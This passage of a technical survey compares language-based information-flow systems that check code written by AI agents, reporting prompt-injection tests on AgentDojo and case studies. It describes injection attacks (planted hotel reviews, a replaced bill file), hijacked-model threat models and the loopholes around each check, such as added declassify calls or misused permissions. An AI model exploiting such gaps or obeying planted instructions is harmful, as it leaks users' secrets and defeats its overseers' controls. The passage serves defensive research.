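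Some side effects don't look like function calls. Rust lets programmers redefine `+` for their own types, and their version could print its arguments. A macro receives only the text of `a + b`, without the types, so it can't determine which version the program will use. Cocoon's macro therefore writes each block out twice, as the two branches of an `if true`. Only the first copy runs, but the compiler also checks the types in the second, where the macro has replaced `+` with a version defined only for standard types, so the program won't compile if the block uses `+` on any other type.

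Cocoon also handles the exceptions that caused most of the false alarms in King and colleagues' study of Java code. When a secret block hits an unrecoverable error, Cocoon catches it at the edge of the block, returns a default value and continues. An outside observer learns nothing, and the programmer doesn't have to prove that the error is impossible. But the mistake becomes harder to notice. If the comparison in `check_pin` failed this way, the block would return the default `false`, and the program would tell the customer that a correct PIN was wrong.

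Lamba and colleagues converted two popular Rust programs, protecting one value in each. In Spotify TUI, a text-only client for the music service, they protected the key that identifies the program to Spotify's servers. In Servo, Mozilla's browser engine, they protected the contents of web responses, which scripts from other sites shouldn't be able to read.

| | Spotify TUI | Servo |
|---|---|---|
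| Lines of code before | 12,169 | 397,141 |
| Lines inserted | 167 | 77 |
| Lines deleted | 54 | 44 |
| Calls to `declassify` | 17 | 1 |
| Compile time before | 14.4 seconds | 312.6 seconds |
| Compile time after | 14.4 seconds | 310.0 seconds |

The difference in Servo's compile time was within measurement error. To find the worst case, the researchers put the main calculations of nine small benchmark programs inside secret blocks. Compile time rose by 7% to 16% for eight of them and by 53% for the ninth. None of the programs became noticeably slower to run.

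These overheads are low, but the two conversions also check rather little. In Spotify TUI, 14 of the 17 declassifications release data because it has to go to a file or to unconverted libraries. In Servo, the single declassification is inside a function that returns the response if the script may read it and an empty one otherwise. It is useful that all code reading the response must go through this function, but Cocoon doesn't track the response after the function returns it, so the check works more like access control than flow control.

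One of the remaining Spotify declassifications releases an error message explaining why a key has the wrong format. The message is harmless because it contains only the key's length or a notice that a character is invalid. But if a later edit put the whole key into the message, the program would still compile, because `declassify` releases whatever the block returns.

### Fewer exceptions, or less visible ones

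Using ordinary libraries with Cocoon is awkward. Spotify TUI stores its settings with Serde, a library that converts data to and from text and doesn't support Cocoon's wrappers. The program has to declassify the settings, call Serde, and wrap the result again. If the programmer forgets to wrap it, the compiler accepts the program and treats the secret as public data.

Ching, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found this weakness and built *Filament*, a Rust library closer to Denning's original design. Labels belong to individual variables, and the programmer marks off a region only where the program branches on a secret. Inside that region, a macro tracks the program-counter label and checks every assignment. In the four programs that both teams converted, Filament needed two such regions, while Cocoon needed 36 secret blocks. For library calls, a macro opens the arguments, runs the function and gives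 the result the join of the arguments' labels, so the programmer can't forget to wrap it.

Ching and colleagues call ten of Cocoon's declassifications in Spotify TUI unnecessary. That count seems generous to Filament, whose macros will pass a secret to any function the program names because Ching and colleagues assume that libraries are trustworthy. In their own version of Spotify TUI, one of these calls writes the secret settings to a file. Cocoon required the word `declassify` there, which a reviewer could search for. Filament leaves fewer chances for honest mistakes, but it lets a hostile programmer release a secret through what looks like an ordinary library call.

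They also converted JPmail, the email client that Hicks and colleagues had written in Jif. The Filament version has 12 declassifications and 2,006 lines, of which 199 carry labels. That is about a tenth, compared with a quarter in the SIF applications, although those were different programs. Neither Cocoon nor Filament has a proof of noninterference.

### Labels that the program creates while it runs

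Cocoon's labels are fixed when the program compiles, so a bank can't use them to give each new customer a label. They also cover only secrecy. *Carapace* (Beardsley, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) extends Cocoon to handle labels that exist only at run time, and adds integrity labels. Violations that involve run-time labels can appear only when the program runs, so programs that use these labels lose some of Cocoon's compile-time checking.

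The wrapper now carries up to four labels, with a compile-time and a run-time label for both secrecy and integrity. The documentation for the published code, PLaSSticity's *Carapace*, lists 16 kinds of block. The right one depends on which run-time labels are in use and whether the block returns nothing, returns protected data, or releases some or all of it. Blocks that declassify or endorse have "trusted" in their names. Choosing among so many blocks might tire a person, but a model can look up the right one each time.

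The three case studies are Servo again; Avail, which finds free times in an Outlook calendar and a Gmail calendar; and Mk48.io, an online ship-combat game with active players. Beardsley and colleagues report that the programs needed relatively few changes and that the extra running time was negligible in most cases. This result is weaker than Cocoon's, which had no measurable effect on running time, but a check made while the program runs has to take some time.

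All three libraries depend on Rust's own rules to keep the wrapper closed. `unsafe` code can bypass those rules, so Lamba and colleagues exclude it from their guarantee. They advise programmers to audit all `unsafe` code, every `declassify`, and the file that lists a program's outside packages.

Banning `unsafe` in a model's code is easy but may not be enough. In *We Need to Talk About the Actual Guarantees of Rust-based Systems*, Tiffany, Agvanian and colleagues studied systems that rely on Rust to contain code supplied by outsiders, and found that even code that counts as "safe" can break the properties these systems need. In one case, such code corrupted the core of RedLeaf, an experimental operating system that uses Rust's rules instead of hardware to keep programs apart.

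### LIO: a label that rises as the program reads

EDAS, a website for managing academic conferences, once let authors work out whether their papers had been accepted before the official announcement. The home screen displayed a session for accepted papers only, so a paper with a session next to it was in. The code worked roughly like this, in the style of Haskell:

```haskell
decision <- getDecision paper
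if decision == Accept
  then do session <- getSession paper
          print author (title ++ session)
  else print author title
```

The decision itself never appears on the screen. This is an implicit flow, like the bank's hint. *Liquid Information Flow Control* (Polikarpova, Stefan and colleagues, 2020) uses the example to compare several tools, including LIO (Labeled IO), a Haskell library that checks flows while a program runs.

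LIO keeps one *current label* for the whole computation, which is the join of the labels of everything the program has opened so far. It starts low, so the program can at first print to anyone. The first line above opens the decision, which raises the current label to match. When the program tries to print to the author, LIO compares the current label with the destination. The author isn't allowed to see the decision yet, so `print` throws an exception.

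The exception happens in both branches, so the author can't tell from the failure whether the paper was accepted. LIO can still leak through a failure, as Fenton's machine did, if a program tries to print in only one branch.

A label that only rises could soon prevent a program from printing anything. LIO limits this with *labelled values*, which a program can store and pass around unopened without raising the current label. The program can also run part of a computation separately and get the result back as a labelled value. The rest of the program keeps its lower label unless it opens that result.

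Researchers have proved noninterference for LIO with any lattice of labels. LIO's main disadvantage is that it catches errors only at run time. The faulty EDAS code compiles, and the programmer discovers the error only when a page fails, perhaps in front of a customer. If an agent runs a script as soon as it is written, a run-time error arrives almost as quickly as a compiler error would, but the script may already have sent two emails before the third one fails.

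### Lifty: inserting the checks that the author left out

Polikarpova and colleagues designed the language Lifty to check policies as detailed as LIO's at compile time. Lifty uses *refinement types*, types with a logical condition attached. For example, the type of natural numbers is "a whole number that is at least 0". In Lifty, the condition can describe who may see a value. The type of `getDecision` includes the condition `phase = Done`, so the decision is hidden from everyone until reviewing is over and visible to everyone afterward.

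When a program prints something, Lifty has to prove that the recipient may see all the data in use at that point. For the EDAS code, it has to prove that if the viewer is the author, then the phase is `Done`. An automatic solver finds that this isn't always true, so the program fails the check.

Lifty then tries to repair the program:

1. The failed proof identifies the read that caused the leak, here `getDecision`.
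2. Lifty works out who must be allowed to see whatever replaces that read, here the author.
3. It collects the possible replacements: the real decision, or a harmless substitute that the programmer has designated, here `NoDecision`.
4. It searches for a condition under which the real decision is safe, finds `phase = Done`, and writes code to test it. The test must not reveal anything secret either.

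The repaired code begins like this:

```haskell
phase <- getPhase
decision <- if phase == Done then getDecision paper
                             else return NoDecision
```

To evaluate Lifty, the researchers wrote three applications without policy checks, as if all the data were public, and had Lifty add the checks. Program sizes in the table are counts of syntax elements, such as names and operators.

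| | Conference manager | Course manager | Health portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request handlers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Handlers that needed repair | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Size of the code as written | 627 | 528 | 282 |
| Size of the policy | 247 | 75 | 95 |
| Size of the checks Lifty added | 276 | 480 | 587 |
| Time to check and repair | 32 seconds | 29 seconds | 62 seconds |

Lifty patched every leak. In the health portal, the added checks were twice as large as the original code, partly because the rules are complicated. For instance, only the doctor treating a patient may see psychiatric records, while any doctor may see other records unless somebody has withheld them. The researchers also wrote the conference manager's checks by hand and found no difference in behavior or speed between their version and Lifty's.

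Of the older designs, Lifty comes closest to checking code by an author who ignores the policy. Honest researchers wrote the three applications, but Polikarpova and colleagues assume that an attacker may write the program, and they prove noninterference for a small core of the language. Lifty has no general `declassify` instruction. Its one instruction for lowering a label works only when the type checker can show that the result reveals nothing. All real exceptions are in the policy, as Bastys and colleagues recommended for untrusted code. The bank would define an operation that compares a guess with the PIN and give its answer a public label. The rest of the program could use that operation but couldn't create another.

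A repaired program is safe, but it may not do what people wanted. In one of the researchers' examples, a page that lists an author's accepted papers shows an empty list after the repair until reviewing ends. That is acceptable, but a payroll program that silently replaced hidden salaries with zeros would print wrong totals. Lifty may also hide more than the policy requires, because both its type checker and its search for conditions are imprecise.

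Lifty is still a prototype. It is a small language that translates into Haskell, so it can work alongside ordinary Haskell code but can't check it. It fetches data one field at a time, while real web applications usually fetch many database records at once. Some natural policies are also hard to write, such as showing a review only to people who have reviewed the same paper.

### Paralegal: privacy rules for the whole program

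Noninterference can forbid a flow but can't require one. Plume, a blogging application, had a bug in which a required flow was missing. When users deleted their accounts, their comments stayed in the database. No secret went anywhere it shouldn't, so Cocoon or Lifty wouldn't detect the bug. *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) presents an analyser for Rust that can find such bugs.

With Paralegal, privacy specialists write the policy in a restricted form of English, using *markers* such as `user_data` and `deletes`, and developers attach these markers to types and functions in the code. The policy for Plume requires, in effect, that every type marked `user_data` reaches a function that deletes it.

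Paralegal then builds a *dependence graph* of the program. Each node is a value at a particular place in the code. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the second, either directly or by deciding which branch runs. Paralegal checks the policy by searching this graph for paths. In Plume, it found no path from comments to deletion.

Rust's types show which arguments a function may change, so when a library's source code isn't available, Paralegal can usually estimate what a function does from its type alone. CodeQL, a widely used analyser from GitHub, needs a hand-written description for many such functions.

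Adam and colleagues wrote 11 policies for eight applications, the largest with almost 200,000 lines, and marked between four and 145 places in each application. Paralegal found seven bugs in three of the applications, including two previously unreported bugs in Lemmy, a discussion platform. Sixteen of Lemmy's request handlers, besides five that the developers already knew about, let users write to deleted communities. Other handlers failed to check for bans, so a banned moderator could lift their own ban.

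Classic lattice-based flow control could express only six of the 11 policies, and four of those six would require changes to the code beyond adding labels. The other five policies included rules that data must be deleted and a rule about which email addresses may receive homework answers.

In exchange for this range, Paralegal gives up the guarantee. Adam and colleagues tell developers to treat it as a bug finder, investigating the violations it reports but not taking a clean result as proof that the program is safe. It can miss flows through `unsafe` code and through data that a program writes to a file and reads back. Its analysis is also conservative, like a type system's, so it sometimes includes flows that can't happen. Under a rule against leaks, such a flow only causes a false alarm, but under a rule that data must be deleted, a false flow to the delete function can hide a real bug.

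Whether an implicit flow counts depends on the policy's wording. "Goes to" covers direct flows of data, while "affects whether" covers control over what runs. A policy that only prevents the PIN from "going to" the reply would miss the friendly hint.

Most of the applications took under 2.2 seconds to check when the analysis covered only the project's own code, and the slowest took 22.5 seconds. Adam and colleagues also ran one policy on nearly three years of changes to a database called Atomic. The policy never needed rewriting, and developers would have had to move a marker once. Writing a correct policy was harder than maintaining one. The researchers wrote policies from each application's documentation and visible behaviour, and the policy matched the program without revision in only two of the eight cases. In another case, the developers of a CAPTCHA service explained that the researchers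 had misunderstood what the service promised its users.

### Which of these suit code written by a model

| | Guarantee | Work for people or models | Ways around the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoon | Aims at termination-insensitive noninterference for secrecy; no proof | Wrap secrets, put code that uses them in blocks, mark functions | `declassify`, an instruction that skips the side-effect check, `unsafe` code |
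| Carapace | Extends Cocoon's approach to integrity and run-time labels | As for Cocoon, with more labels and kinds of block | Trusted blocks, `unsafe` code |
| LIO | Noninterference, with a proof; checks at run time | Label data and destinations, arrange code so that the current label stays low | Wrong labels, code that doesn't go through the library |
| Lifty | Noninterference, with a proof for the core language; checks at compile time | Write a policy for each source and sink; Lifty can add the missing checks | Wrong policies, mistakes in the trusted operations |
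| Paralegal | None; reports the violations it finds | Specialists write policies, developers attach markers | Missing markers, `unsafe` code, flows through files or databases |

If a bank keeps its software in Rust and expects nothing worse than careless mistakes from a model, Cocoon or Carapace is a reasonable choice. A model that can already write Rust needs only a few new macros. Paralegal works well alongside either, because it can check duties such as deletion. Its markers need some care, though, because if a model adds a new type of customer record and doesn't mark it, the policy won't cover that type.

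The ways around each check matter more if an attacker may have hijacked the model. A model that can write anywhere in a Cocoon program can add a call to `.declassify()`. The bank could keep functions like `check_pin` in a file that the model can't edit, and reject any other file that contains `declassify`, `unsafe`, or the instruction that skips the side-effect check. Lifty is better protected by default because its exceptions are outside the program, but it's the least ready for real use.

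Short scripts are a harder case because agents write many of them in Python, where any code can read the contents of any wrapper and no compiler checks types before the program runs. A `Secret` type in Python would help an honest author be careful, but a hostile author could still read the secret. Compile time isn't much of an obstacle, since Lamba and colleagues' Battleship game, which has about 400 lines, compiled in 2.3 seconds with Cocoon.

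## Type-checking programs that agents write and run

Since a wrapper like Cocoon's can't stop hostile Python code, several research groups have made agents write their scripts in a typed language and put the compiler between the model and the computer. The compiler acts as a gate:

1. The model receives a request and a list of functions it may call, along with their types.
2. The model writes a short program.
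3. The compiler checks the whole program against a policy that people have written into those types.
4. If the check fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again up to a fixed limit.
5. If the check succeeds, the program runs and its output goes back to the model.

Nobody has to read the program before it runs. People write the types and their supporting library once, and many scripts can share them. The model can't edit the library, so if the library doesn't expose `declassify`, the bank doesn't have to search every script for it.

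### How TACIT lets a model work with a record it can't read

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities in Types) in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. TACIT type-checks the Scala 3 programs that an agent writes before they run. They assume that the agent's model may be careless, hijacked or fully cooperating with an attacker. They trust the compiler, TACIT's library, the system that runs the program and, optionally, a second model on the bank's own machines.

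Suppose the bank's support agent has to find out why a customer can't log in. It could write this:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/bank/customers") {
  val record = readClassified("/bank/customers/4711.txt")
  val locked = record.map(text => text.contains("LOCKED"))
  println(locked)
}
```

The bank has marked this folder as classified, so `readClassified` returns the record's text in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can't take the text out. It can only pass a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which runs the function on the text and wraps the result. To prevent leaks, `map` accepts only pure functions.

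Scala's ordinary types don't show whether a function is pure, so TACIT uses *capture checking*, an experimental feature of Scala 3. A *capability* is a value that gives the code holding it permission to use a resource, such as a file or the network. With capture checking, each function's type lists the capabilities the function may use, called its *capture set*.

| Function | Type | Does `map` accept it? |
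|---|---|---|
| `text => text.length` | `String -> Int` | Yes, because the capture set is empty |
| `text => file.write(text)` | `String ->{file} Unit` | No, because it can write to a file |
| `text => println(text)` | `String ->{io} Unit` | No, because it can print |

The compiler infers these sets, so the model rarely has to write them. As with Cocoon, a function that compared a guess with a wrapped PIN would produce a wrapped hint, so the rule covers both explicit and implicit flows.

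Capture sets also limit how long a permission lasts. The file system capability exists only inside the `requestFileSystem` block. If the block returned a function that reads files later, that function's type would include the capability, and the compiler would reject the program.

Ordinary Scala has features that could break the guarantee, such as casts that change a value's type without a check. TACIT compiles the agent's code in *safe mode*, which forbids unchecked casts, annotations that switch off checks, and reflection (finding and using parts of a program by name while it runs). Safe mode also limits which library code that code can call. If a library author marks a module `@assumeSafe`, the compiler accepts it without applying these restrictions, so the module becomes part of the *trusted base*, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold.

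TACIT handles exceptions while the program runs. If a function inside `map` fails, TACIT hides the error message, which could contain the secret. Like Cocoon's default values, this makes mistakes harder to notice. The user may see only an empty result, according to the instructions for one set of TACIT agents.

The last line of the script prints `locked`, which is still wrapped. TACIT shows `Classified(****)` on the channel that returns to the agent's model and `true` on the employee's own terminal, so the employee gets the answer without revealing it to the company that runs the model. This also prevents a script from printing a credential into the model's context.

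When a question requires reading the record rather than searching its text, the agent can use a function called `chat` to send the wrapped record to the bank's own model and get a wrapped summary back. But the agent can't choose its next step based on anything in a wrapper. For example, it couldn't email only the customers whose accounts are locked, because sending an email isn't pure and the condition is secret.

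### What the leak tests show

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, making 120 trials, and added 11 malicious requests. Five of those requests asked for secrets outright, and six used a cover story, such as an administrator rotating passwords in an emergency. A trial counted as a leak if any secret text appeared in the agent's output. Each model went through all 131 trials both with and without the wrapper.

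| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 120 injection trials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks in 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Trials without a leak | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Injection trials in which the agent completed its task | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The wrapper didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. Claude did better with it, perhaps because without it the model often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

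The injection trials are weak evidence of the wrapper's benefit, because nearly all the injections failed without it. Most of the evidence comes from only 11 malicious requests. All the attacks tried to persuade the model to leak, and none had a capable model spend days looking for a hole in the compiler or the library, which is what a determined attacker would try next. The rule about pure functions is a better reason for confidence than the perfect score. The type system underneath capture checking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that a proof for safe mode is still to come.

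They also ran TACIT on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in which agents do office work while attackers plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. Its four built-in domains are banking, a workspace with email and files, Slack messaging, and travel. One of the 1,926 attacks across two models succeeded.

In that case the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a second hotel in the first one's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user word for word. AgentDojo searches the answer for the second hotel's name, so it counted the attack as a success. The policy allows public reviews to reach the user, so no forbidden flow occurred.

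The agents completed between 40% and 69% of their tasks, depending on the domain and model. Odersky and colleagues call this comparable to CaMeL, an earlier defence in which a model writes restricted Python and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. The comparison is fair for banking, but in the workspace domain the model o4-mini-high completed 81% of tasks with CaMeL and 53% with TACIT.

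The AgentDojo version may also have been less strict than the secrecy tests. Its instructions cover side effects inside the functions that agents pass to `map`, and its function for sending money lists no capability. Hidden text could apparently influence some actions. The attacks may have failed mainly because the agent's own model never read the hidden text.

### Whether models can write code that passes

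Capture checking is new and rare, so models have been trained on few examples of it. Even so, Odersky and colleagues found that three models did slightly better on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations, when they wrote Scala than when they made ordinary tool calls. Each model handled airline and retail customers, and all six scores were higher with Scala, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Structured results and helpful error messages may have contributed. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed a retry, usually just one, and compiling took less than a second.

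On SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 real software problems from GitHub, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems.

These benchmarks measure whether a model can write typed Scala, not how well it works with secrets, since the customer records in τ²-bench weren't wrapped. The errors that Odersky and colleagues list from τ²-bench are mundane, such as forgetting to handle a missing value or mistyping a dollar sign.

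Later work from the same laboratory gives a less favourable picture. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program contain gaps that a model fills while the program runs. A programmer marks a gap by writing `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in plain language and `T` is the type of the result. When execution reaches the gap, the model receives the request, the surrounding code and a list of the variables available there. The compiler then checks the model's code as if a person had written it there.

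Suppose the bank's program counts failed logins and asks a model for the number of attempts left:

```scala
var tries = 2
val left: Int = agent("count this attempt, return how many of 3 remain")
// the model writes:
//   tries += 1
//   s"${3 - tries} left"
```

The model's code returns text where the program needs a number, so the compiler rejects all of it and `tries` stays at 2. In Python, the first line would have run before the error was detected, and a second attempt would count the same login twice.

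The model's code can contain further gaps, each with its own type. This removes one of TACIT's limitations, which is that the agent writes the function for `map` before anyone has seen what is in the wrapper. With LACUNA, that function can contain a gap for the bank's own model to fill, and that model reads the record and writes code to suit it. The compiler checks the new code too, and still requires it to be pure.

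LACUNA's basic check covers only names and types, so keeping data secret requires the optional capture checking. Zhao and colleagues also recommend safe mode, because otherwise a program can use reflection or start an outside process without holding any capability.

The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks from τ²-bench with LACUNA and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-point gap is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. On the retail tasks, the score fell from 80.9% with ordinary tool calls to 58.8% with LACUNA, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs. In one domain, the compiler rejected 89% of the programs written by a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

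The two studies used different models, and LACUNA is more demanding because the model's code controls the whole conversation. Zhao and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning. Strong models probably lose little by writing typed code for single steps, but the LACUNA results are a reason not to assume the same for every model and design.

LACUNA was slightly less secure on AgentDojo as well, where eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded. Zhao and colleagues explain that capture checking can't stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a permission the task needs. If the bank lets an agent send emails, checking permissions alone doesn't determine which emails it should send.

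### ELBA: permissions in types, labels at run time

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole application, including the code that people write around the agent. Its system, ELBA, uses Haskell, where a function's type already shows whether it has side effects.

A programmer calls a function named `agent` with a prompt and a list of permitted functions, and the surrounding code determines the type of the result. If that type is a plain number, the program the model writes can only calculate a number. A program that deletes files and then returns the right number has a different type, so the compiler rejects it. Safe Haskell, a restricted form of Haskell, blocks the usual ways around this rule.

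Types can also record where data came from. Zhou and colleagues built an assistant that compiles lists of academic references, all of which must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The database function returns entries of type `Trusted Bib`, and only entries of that type can go into the reference file. The model's code can sort and filter these entries but can't create new ones. In 100 tasks, the assistant wrote 925 references, none with a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with a web search tool wrote 1,002, of which 19 were false.

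An agent in ELBA often can't write a complete program at the start, because it may need to see a search result before deciding what to do next. It then passes the result to a *subagent*, which writes a new program under the same or stricter restrictions.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this nesting is safe, in the sense that any property the host language guarantees for all well-typed programs also holds for programs with agent calls, as long as the compiler checks each generated program before it runs. The proof replaces every agent call with an ordinary function that queries the model, checks the reply and runs it. Because the number of nested calls has a limit, these replacements eventually leave a program without agent calls, to which the language's own guarantee applies. The theorem is useful, but it does not fix a weak policy or a faulty library.

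ELBA reuses LIO, the library that tracks a current label as a program runs, to control information flow. When a subagent reads a web page, its current label changes to show that the page's owner may have influenced it. If the subagent then tries to do something that requires the user's authority, LIO stops it with an error. The compiler ensures that the program goes through LIO, but LIO checks the labels only at run time.

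### What the policy costs

Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. All four models resisted every attack even without the flow policy, so the standard benchmark couldn't show whether the policy worked.

To make the models obey the attacks, the researchers replaced a subagent's real task with the attacker's text, as the only instruction, whenever its input contained the marker that AgentDojo's attacks use. They ran each of the 105 combinations of task and attack seven times per model.

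| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy (of 735) | Attacks resisted, policy (of 735) | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

AgentDojo's automatic scoring conflicted with the policy in 29 of the 2,940 runs because it counts opening a certain web address as a successful attack. Zhou and colleagues read all 29 and found no violation.

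This is a better test than TACIT's because the result doesn't depend on how well a model resists persuasion. It covers the worst case for the model, but not for the policy. The attacks had only five fixed goals, and one was just to open a web address, which the policy doesn't forbid in itself. An attacker who knew the policy would look for something harmful that it allows.

The policy reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. Even with no attack, the models completed 14 to 18 of the 21 tasks without the policy and 8 to 10 with it. Writing typed code explains very little of this loss, since ELBA averaged about one retry per eight runs, and only seven of 2,688 runs used up all their retries.

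The policy itself causes this, because it limits a model that has read untrusted text to the authority of that text's source. This stops an attacker's web page from making an agent send messages in the user's name, but it also stops the agent when the user has asked it to read a page and act on it. The rule is based only on where data came from, so it treats both cases the same way.

Whether the policy is worth the lost usefulness depends on the job. Attacks seem to be rare, judging by Nakibly and Babo's counts on GitHub, while the policy blocks useful work every day. Losing two fifths of its usefulness would make no sense for an assistant that tidies a calendar. But if an agent can move money or read every customer's record, a single successful attack could do more harm than years of blocked tasks. A bank could also let employees approve blocked actions one at a time. At ELBA's rates, they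 would have to review actions in a large share of all tasks, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

The size of the loss also depends on the design. With its policy on, CaMeL completed four to six of the same 21 tasks, about half as many as ELBA. But ELBA took about three times as long, because it has the model write new programs as data comes in.

### LLMbda: a proof that allows for a random author

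Zhou and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper that many of these tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) quote this remark and propose endorsement as the remedy. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. Its interpreter checks labels as the program runs, and it has no type checker.

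LLMbda treats the conversation with the model as a variable with its own label, because a conversation can leak a secret even if the program never copies the secret into it. Suppose a program sends the model the message "Remember that x is true" only if a secret PIN is above 5000, then prompts it for the value of x. The model's answer reveals something about the PIN. To prevent such leaks, LLMbda's interpreter stops the program when it tries to write to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret.

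The main result is a noninterference theorem that covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. Earlier definitions of noninterference don't quite fit this case because they compare two individual runs, and a model's output is partly random, so the same program can produce different results from the same data.

Take two values of the secret. Let P(x) be the probability that the program finishes with the public result x for the first value, and Q(x) the probability for the second. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, since the program might never finish. The theorem guarantees that for every such pair there is some R for which

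> R(x) ≥ P(x) and R(x) ≥ Q(x) for every x, and the sum of R(x) over all x is at most 1.

To test this, take the larger of P(x) and Q(x) for each result and add these up. Suppose a program gives these results for two different PINs:

| | "yes" | "no" | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN 4000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| PIN 7000 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The larger values are 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 1, so the definition allows this. The two PINs might differ only in when the program hangs. If the program instead always finishes, and outputs "yes" with probability 0.6 for one PIN and 0.5 for the other, the larger values are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no". These add up to 1.1, so the program leaks.

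If a program always finishes, the definition requires P and Q to be identical. If the model's replies aren't random, the definition is the same as ordinary termination-insensitive noninterference. In between, the leak is limited, because half the sum of the differences between P(x) and Q(x) can't exceed the average probability of not finishing, which is 0.1 in the table.

Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and wrote the interpreter in Lean too. The theorems therefore apply to the code that runs the agent. They don't cover the network connection to the model, or the source labels and sink checks that people write.

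A run that the interpreter stops for breaking the policy counts as one that never finishes, so the theorem allows a small leak each time. These leaks could add up over many retries. Garby and colleagues found this weakness in CaMeL, which retries failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Their own agent, Randori, avoids it by having the model test its program on an imitation of the bank until it works, and only then run it on the real one.

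In tests of Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs failed, both on the same pair of task and attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, which labels can't distinguish from a real bill.

Without attacks, Randori completed between 65% and 75% of its tasks. CaMeL completed 67% and 71% with its policy off, on the two models Garby and colleagues tried, and 37.5% with it on. There were only 16 different tasks, so the margin of error on each of these figures is between about 19 and 27 percentage points. Randori's advantage comes partly from letting the model write endorsements into its own program, which the other systems don't allow. When Garby and colleagues removed this permission, the completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points on the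 two models they retested.

They also point out that 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed an action that the agent's program would never contain. An attacker can't make a program send money if it only adds up past payments and the model wrote it before reading any untrusted text. High scores on AgentDojo can therefore result as much from writing the program first as from the quality of the agent's labels.

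### Which checks happen before the run

These systems all stop an agent from passing a labelled secret directly to a forbidden sink. They differ in when they do so and whether they also catch implicit flows.

| System | Before the program runs | While the program runs | Implicit flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Types and capture sets | File paths, exceptions, hidden output | Covered for data in the wrapper |
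| LACUNA | Types and names; capture sets if switched on | Limits on retries and nesting | Covered only with capture checking and a wrapper |
| ELBA with LIO | Types and permitted side effects | Labels | Covered |
| LLMbda | Nothing | Labels | Covered |
| CaMeL | Limits on which Python features the model may use | Labels | Misses some branches that don't run |
| Fides | Nothing about the flow of secrets | Labels on the agent's tool calls | Ignored for secrecy, by design |

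Fides is another defence that tracks labels on what an agent reads and does. Garby and colleagues explain that its secrecy guarantee deliberately leaves out control flow. CaMeL tracks control flow, but raises a variable's label only when an assignment runs. Fenton found this weakness in the 1970s, and Garby and colleagues show that a version of his short program can leak a secret without CaMeL catching it. Only a hijacked model would be likely to write such a program.

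Checking a program before it runs has a practical advantage for agents that act on the world. When TACIT rejects a program, nothing has happened yet and the model can try again, whereas LIO can stop a program halfway through its work. But run-time labels can refer to customers and websites that were unknown when the program compiled. ELBA combines the two approaches, using types to determine what kinds of action are possible and labels to determine whose data may go where, which seems sensible for a bank.

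### Asking for types without a gate

Asking models to use types well would be simpler than requiring their programs to pass a type checker before running. Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025), in *TypePilot*, tried this in Scala with open models that are now old. They compared a plain request, a request that also asked the model to use Scala's type system for safety, and a three-step process called TypePilot. In TypePilot, one copy of the model writes the code, a second lists its weaknesses, and a third rewrites it using types to fix them.

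The researchers reported detailed results for three coding models on five small tasks that invite injection attacks, such as searching for a file whose name a user supplies. They judged the resulting 15 programs for each method by hand.

| Method | Fully resistant to injection | Partly resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 of 15 | 0 |
| Request to use types | 6 of 15 | 3 |
| TypePilot | 14 of 15 | 1 |

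Asking for types helped somewhat, and the longer process helped a lot. In the file search, for example, TypePilot produced a `Filename` type that a program can create only from permitted characters. One of its 15 programs resisted injection but didn't work or didn't compile.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from types, because TypePilot also added a security review, and Sternfeld and colleagues didn't test the same three steps without the instruction about types. They did find that TypePilot did better than a method in which the model plans before writing. None of the tasks involved keeping a secret.

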